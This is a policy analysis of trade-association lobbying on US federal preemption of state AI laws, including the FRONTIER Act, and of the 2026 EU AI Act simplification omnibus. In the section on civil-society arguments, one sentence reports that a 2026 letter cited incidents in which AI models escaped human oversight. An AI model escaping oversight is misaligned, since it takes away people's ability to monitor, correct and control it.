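The White House published legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the urgency of the recommendations but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", which left room for CCIA to oppose a national rule it found too restrictive.

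On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page text would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes this as raising the leading state laws to national standards.

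The associations liked the national standard more than the duties attached to it. NetChoice applauded the draft's sponsors, "especially because it creates a federal standard". But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, warned that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties might expose trade secrets, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. BSA (2026) called the draft a "strong basis" for bipartisan work and said it would send comments on definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting. TechNet said the draft should advance the conversation about national rules that avoid a patchwork, but it did not endorse any particular provision.

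Members of both parties opposed the preemption clause. Republican Representative Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter". The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), from a group of House Democrats, said the draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

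### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It applies above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with a company's size. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents.
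- Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a federally licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the Secretary can renew it on a new finding.

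The July bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the bill's targets, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers laws already in force. The invented 24-hour rule concerns incident reporting, so the bill would have preempted it if a state had passed it afterwards.

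The bill would have left in place most of the state laws CCIA has fought. It preserved laws protecting minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. California's chatbot laws would have stayed, as would most of Connecticut's SB 5, which CCIA had asked the governor in May to veto because of the risk of fragmentation.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, promised a "uniform national standard", but developers would also have had to accept stricter rules in exchange for escaping the three state frontier laws. SB 53 requires no audits and caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation *per day*. None of the three state laws lets an official suspend a model as the Secretary of Commerce could under the Act.

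This may explain who praised the bill. Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* quotes people from nine organisations: the Institute for Law & AI, Fathom, the Alliance for a Better Future, Secure AI Now, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Encode AI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Canary Institute for AI Policy. These are research and advocacy groups, several focused on AI safety, and none is a technology trade association. The absence of trade associations proves little, though, because a sponsor chooses whom to quote.

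Even some supporters disliked the timing. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, wanted preemption delayed because it would start immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. BSA and CCIA had also said in state debates that auditing was immature, but they concluded that the audits should be delayed.

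On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that switches to floor preemption. State laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does, including the 24-hour rule, would stay in force.

### Where each association stood

The table covers CCIA, TechNet, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, BSA, ITI and the US Chamber. An association with no listed position may still have lobbied in private.

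| Step | Signed, supported or praised | Objected, had reservations or was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, May to July 2025 | CCIA argued for preemption | No objection identified |
| Second attempt, November to December 2025 | CCIA and the US Chamber | No objection identified |
| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | NetChoice endorsed its aim | No objection identified |
| Coalition letter, 28 January 2026 | CCIA and NetChoice signed | TechNet, Chamber of Progress, BSA, ITI and the US Chamber did not sign |
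| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | CCIA welcomed its urgency | CCIA warned against overly restrictive rules |
| Great American AI Act draft, 4 June 2026 | NetChoice and BSA praised it; TechNet gave a guarded welcome | NetChoice objected to audits and data sharing; BSA reserved comment on audits and thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | No praise identified | None of the seven appears in Trahan's list of supporters |
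| Floor preemption, 19 November 2026 | No praise identified | No objection identified |

### What the $600 billion depends on

The associations mainly argue that differing state laws are expensive. In the CCIA paper *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA chief economist Trevor Wagener estimated that preemption would be worth $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, with $561 billion from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper procurement.

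The revenue figure is based on a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $659 billion that year. Federal revenue averages 17.3% of GDP, so the Treasury would collect an extra $114 billion in 2035. Adding the smaller gains from earlier years brings the total to $561 billion.

Wagener credits preemption with the entire gain. He compares a baseline without the 1.5% boost to a future with preemption and the full boost, but Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of preemption. The $561 billion figure would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP for ten years unless Congress overrode state laws. Wagener himself claims only that "most" of the benefits would arrive too late to count. He also reports that workers who use AI are already 15% more productive on average, in a year when states enacted 131 AI laws.

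The figure is much smaller under less extreme assumptions. If state laws prevented a tenth of AI's gain, the lost revenue would be about $56 billion. If they delayed all of it by a year, the loss would be about $114 billion, because the last and largest year of gains would fall outside the ten-year window. Wagener calls his estimate conservative because it uses Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of the four he considered. Using that forecast lowers the assumed gain from AI, but not the share of the gain assumed to depend on preemption.

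The procurement figure is smaller but has similar problems. The government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. Wagener supposes that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among these contractors by 20%, multiplies that by the 15% productivity gain, and gets savings of 3%, or $39 billion. He gives no source for the 20%. The calculation is also correct only if an additional 20% of all the contractors' workers start using AI. If 40% of workers already used it and that number rose by a fifth, the savings would be 1.2%, or about $16 billion. The government would save the full amount only if contractors passed all of it on in lower prices.

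Wagener had used a similar method six months earlier in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), which produced the $269 billion figure. He changed both parts of that estimate in the later version, though not because of new evidence about state laws. He cut the productivity gain from 25% to 15%, which lowered the procurement savings from $65 billion to $39 billion. The revenue estimate rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because he let AI's boost grow over time instead of treating it as a flat $120 billion a year.

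Differing laws still have costs. Companies have to track them, and a fixed legal cost hurts a small company more than a large one. But different laws don't necessarily conflict. A company facing reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours can meet both by reporting within 24. Complying with both laws is impossible only when one state requires what another forbids, and Wagener doesn't name two laws that do this. The small-business argument is also weak for frontier laws, whose main duties fall on very large developers. It works better for laws on chatbots or automated decisions, which can apply to much smaller firms, but the FRONTIER Act would have left most of those laws in place.

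### The case for keeping state laws

On 25 November 2025, 36 attorneys general asked Congress to reject a moratorium. They represented 32 states, including Republican-led ones such as Tennessee, Utah and South Carolina, as well as the District of Columbia and three territories. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, they argued that states can respond quickly to new harms and already have laws against explicit deepfakes, deception of voters, algorithmic rent-setting and spam calls. Most of the twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws also let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

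This is a strong argument against a moratorium, which could have suspended many of those laws without replacing them, but a weaker one against the July FRONTIER Act, which left nearly all of them in place.

Civil-society groups' newer argument is about frontier models themselves. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations, including Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, sent Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They pointed to that summer's incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and argued that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Encode AI signed, although it had praised the July bill's direction two months earlier. Although the signers didn't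 spell this out, a floor would also let states act if the federal standard soon looked too weak, without waiting for Congress to amend it.

### The bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The original FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of Trahan's revised version, though she says they are still talking. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress convenes in January will expire, and Democrats will then control the House.

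The competing bills offer the associations even less. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two proposals from early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

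In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have been proposing mandatory testing before deployment since autumn 2025. The Fortune opinion piece *Congress needs an AI framework now* warned in August 2026 that the fight over preemption might prevent needed safety legislation from passing. Trahan's switch to a floor avoids that fight with the states but also removes the industry's main reason to support her bill.

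### What the associations would give in return

The associations want one national rule, but they don't support every federal proposal. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, R Street Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, were among the groups that opposed the CHAT Act, Senator Jon Husted's bill to protect children from companion chatbots. According to R Street's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*, their main objection was that the bill would make users verify their age. Companies would have to collect identity documents or facial scans, which hackers might steal.

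The groups also said the bill would cover ChatGPT, Siri and customer support bots. That is doubtful, because the definition they quote covers only systems whose "primary purpose" is simulating interpersonal or emotional interaction. Their privacy objection is stronger, and it would apply equally to a state law. They suggested applying existing laws to chatbots before writing new ones.

In their statements on preemption, none of the seven associations names a safety duty it would accept in exchange. TechNet came closest in 2024, when it asked Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent in law, but that would have placed a duty on the government rather than on companies. BSA praised the June draft for strengthening the institute's successor and postponed giving its view on audits. NetChoice wanted the national standard without the draft's audits. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast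 was still asking whether CCIA would accept a federal floor, and whether the industry would accept audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections in exchange for preemption.

Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, so some companies may have to respond before their trade associations do.

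## The EU AI Act and the 2026 simplification talks

The EU already has a single AI law for its whole market, which is what the associations want from Congress. In Brussels they have instead lobbied over how much the AI Act requires and when its obligations begin. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with obligations due to start in stages until August 2027.

The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some are standalone systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. Annex I sorts those product laws into two sections. Manufacturers of products under Section A must comply with both the AI Act and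 their sector's law, while those under Section B mainly follow their sector's law, which the EU is supposed to update with matching AI requirements. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its labelling rules require developers of generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect (Article 50(2)), and organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts to disclose that AI made them (Article 50(4)).

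### The campaign for a delay

On 17 January 2025, BSA and seven other associations complained about how the Commission was implementing the Act. BSA (2025) did not name the others in its announcement. Orgalim's *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) is the same text, so Orgalim, a federation of European manufacturers, was probably one of them. It is unclear whether CCIA Europe signed. The eight groups opposed a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. They also argued that a draft code of practice for general-purpose models went beyond the Act, especially on copyright.

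CCIA Europe signed a statement against the directive later that month, along with BSA, DOT Europe, ITI, Orgalim, the pharmaceutical federation EFPIA and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) (MedTech Europe, 2025). The Commission withdrew the directive in February, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025).

In March 2025, CCIA also joined the US Chamber and other groups in asking the Trump administration to "assertively engage foreign governments" over AI rules that burden American companies. Their complaints included the EU's rules, according to Agence Europe's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*.

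CCIA Europe asked EU leaders on 26 June 2025 to pause the Act until "all the missing elements are in place", Stieffatre reported in *'AI Act'*. The most important of these were technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, and standards specify how developers can do this. Authorities presume that a company following the standards complies with the law. Only a few standards would be ready by mid-2026, according to estimates in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), although the first high-risk rules were due to apply that August.

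On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year halt to some rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission would not offer a general "grace period" at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had said in June that the Commission should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards were late. The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 as planned.

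On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which would postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission could bring either date forward if it decided that standards and guidance were ready, giving companies six months' notice for stand-alone systems and twelve for products. CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) accepted the later dates but called for them to be fixed, arguing that six months was too short and that companies could not plan around a movable deadline.

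### The statements of March and April 2026

The industry then split into two coalitions, much as the opponents of California's SB 1047 had in 2024. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), dated 12 March, has 48 signers, mostly national technology associations, employers' groups and manufacturers. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 10 April, has 15 signers, including CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, ITI, Chamber of Progress and AmCham EU. Only ACEA, the European carmakers' association, signed both.

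Both coalitions wanted to move products from Section A to Section B, and this was the March signers' central request. They argued that makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment would otherwise have to show that they comply with both their sector's rules and the AI Act, with overlapping paperwork and slower certification. Part of the problem, as DIGITALEUROPE had explained in February, was that the organisations that certify such products are not automatically qualified, or willing, to certify AI.

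The March signers' cost figures are less convincing. They wrote that a small company developing a high-risk system might pay up to €319,000 initially and €150,000 a year afterwards, or €600,000 initially on a higher estimate. These are the costs of complying with the AI Act, not the extra cost of duplicate rules. A manufacturer in Section B would still have to meet similar requirements once the EU added them to its sector's law. The signers' headline figure of €500 billion a year covers EU regulation in general, and DIGITALEUROPE produced it by scaling up a 2014 estimate.

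The March signers wanted the Commission to propose the delay as a separate law, so that Parliament and the member states could adopt it quickly and take more time over the rest, while the April signers wanted a swift agreement on the whole package. The March signers pointed out that the EU had passed a separate delay to its sustainability rules in 2025, which Parliament approved less than two months after the Commission proposed it. DIGITALEUROPE feared that without a separate delay, the August deadline would force legislators to accept a weak reform. In January, CCIA Europe had suggested a separate delay, but only if talks stalled.

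The dates of the two statements partly explain this. By 10 April both Parliament and the member states had backed fixed deadlines, so a separate law was less necessary. The European Parliament (2026) had adopted its amendments on 26 March, so the April signers could endorse its Section B amendment.

The March signers also asked legislators to align the timetable with that of the wider digital omnibus, a parallel proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity. They wanted the AI Act to be more consistent with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, on how companies may use data to develop AI. They gave no details, but in February DIGITALEUROPE had objected to the two laws having separate rules on using sensitive personal data, such as health records, to check AI systems for bias.

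The April signers concentrated on labelling and did not mention data protection. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period for Article 50(2), covering only generative AI systems already on the market by August 2026. The signers wanted 12 months, and wanted to include Article 50(4) and new systems. They had a point about new systems. If one company launched an image generator in July 2026 and a competitor launched a similar one in September, the first company would have until February 2027 to mark its images, while the second would have to mark them from launch. But a 12-month grace period for all systems would in effect postpone the rule until August 2027.

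CCIA Europe had asked for more in January. It wanted to postpone marking AI-written text until effective technology existed, and to exempt computer code entirely because marks might stop the code from working properly.

The April signers also wanted to end registration for systems "not classified as high-risk". That phrase makes the duty sound broader than it is, because the duty applies only when a system is used in one of the Act's high-risk areas and its developer has decided that an exemption applies. A company might conclude, for example, that its recruitment software only reformats CVs and therefore poses no significant risk. Registration makes that judgement public. Without it, a regulator might learn about the software only after someone complained.

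The April signers supported a proposed ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They asked legislators to keep the ban consistent with the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices.

### How far membership explains the difference

The March signers include associations for construction equipment, machine tools and medical technology, whose members already face product-safety checks. Stieffatre describes CCIA Europe's members as large, mainly American digital companies, such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Most of the other April signers represent internet, software or marketing companies. Neither coalition explained why it chose its topics, but labelling probably mattered more to the April signers' members because many of them build or use generative AI, and the rules would apply within months.

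Membership does not explain all of these requests and omissions. DIGITALEUROPE's February paper had requested both a 12-month grace period on labelling and a complete end to registration for exempt systems. DIGITALEUROPE may have left these requests out in March because they mattered little to the manufacturers it was recruiting. CCIA Europe's January paper did not ask to move products to Section B. The main EU vehicle-safety laws were already in Section B, so the April request to move products there may not have come from ACEA.

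The coalitions are not fixed, either. When members of both coalitions faced possible lawsuits under the liability directive, CCIA Europe, BSA, DOT Europe and ITI signed the same statement as Orgalim, MedTech Europe and EFPIA. But their priorities have differed since the Act was being drafted. DOT Europe's *AI Act*, a joint statement, opposed adding copyright duties, and all six of its signers, including CCIA and BSA, signed again in April 2026. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), a different coalition was already warning about conflicts with sector laws.

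### Civil-society objections

Digital rights and consumer groups opposed a delay from the start. On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the consumer organisation BEUC, told the Commission that it lacked "credible evidence" for deregulation (Stieffatre, *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*). EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objected again in September, arguing that every further delay weakened people's rights and the EU's credibility (Biometric Update, *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*).

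The argument about evidence was weakest on the high-risk deadlines, because the standards really were late, and stronger on the rest of the omnibus. Shortly before the final negotiations, 40 organisations, including EDRi and Access Now but not BEUC, signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. They pointed out that the Commission had produced no impact assessment, said it had not consulted the public adequately, and asked the EU to reject the omnibus altogether.

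The signers welcomed the decision by Parliament and the member states to keep registration, but objected that developers would no longer have to record why they claimed an exemption or in which countries they sold the system. They also opposed making equality and human rights bodies request documents through market regulators instead of directly from companies and public institutions.

On Annex I, they objected that Parliament's version would require thirteen delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. They argued that this would complicate the Act and weaken protection from medical AI. Regulators and companies working across several sectors might well find thirteen sets of rules harder to follow than one, but a company that makes only lifts would need to follow only the rules for lifts.

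### What became law

Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

| Request | Signers | Final law |
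|---|---|---|
| Move products from Section A to Section B | March and April | Only machinery moved |
| Delay the deadlines through a separate law | March | No, the delay stayed in the omnibus |
| Align the timetable with the digital omnibus | March | No, the AI part finished first |
| Align the AI Act better with the GDPR | March | Limited changes |
| Fixed deadlines for high-risk systems | April | Yes, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
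| 12-month grace period for Article 50(2) | April | No, four months |
| Grace period for Article 50(4) | April | No |
| Grace period for new systems | April | No |
| End registration for exempt systems | April | No, but developers submit less information |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | April | Yes, from 2 December 2026 |

The two coalitions, which had 62 members between them, and Parliament supported moving products to Section B, but only one of the twelve laws in Section A moved, the one on machinery. Machinery makers will still have to meet the substance of the AI Act's requirements, because the Commission must add matching ones to machinery law by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stayed in Section A, although the Commission had proposed moving them in a separate health package.

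Other manufacturers got smaller concessions. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify when they can skip an AI Act duty because their sector's law protects people at least as well. The simplification law also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance, unless a failure would endanger people's health or safety. A product no longer counts as high-risk if it needs outside certification only because of radio interference that doesn't affect health or safety. This change helps some of the radio equipment makers that the March signers mentioned.

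The fixed deadlines are the April signers' clearest success, although Parliament and the member states already agreed on them when the signers welcomed them. In January, before Parliament settled its position, CCIA Europe had asked for fixed dates. But legislators had their own reason to act, and the law cites the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

The April signers got a shorter grace period for labelling than the Commission had first offered. The Commission had proposed six months, the signers had asked for twelve, and the law allowed four. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), while new systems had to comply from 2 August. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission had by then published guidelines and that a voluntary code on marking was available, which weakened the signers' argument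 about missing guidance.

Neither side got everything it wanted on registration. Developers must still register exempt systems and document their assessment, which regulators can ask to see. They no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or list the countries where they sell the systems. As the open letter's signers had feared, equality and human rights bodies must go through market regulators to obtain documents under the AI Act, but they keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

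CCIA Europe's own requests had mixed results. It had supported the Commission's plan to drop companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, but the law only softens that duty. It had also asked legislators to extend concessions for small companies to companies of every size, arguing that size is a poor measure of risk. CCIA and its partners had made a similar argument against SB 53 in California. The EU law extends several concessions to medium-sized companies, but not to large ones. It also confirms, as CCIA Europe had asked, that meeting the EU's cybersecurity requirements for digital products can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already contained that rule.

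The March signers' request on data protection remains largely unresolved. The new law lets more companies use sensitive personal data to check their systems for bias, but it keeps the strict conditions that DIGITALEUROPE had criticised. Broader changes to the GDPR are part of the digital omnibus, which was still in the legislative process when the AI omnibus was adopted, according to DLA Piper (2026).
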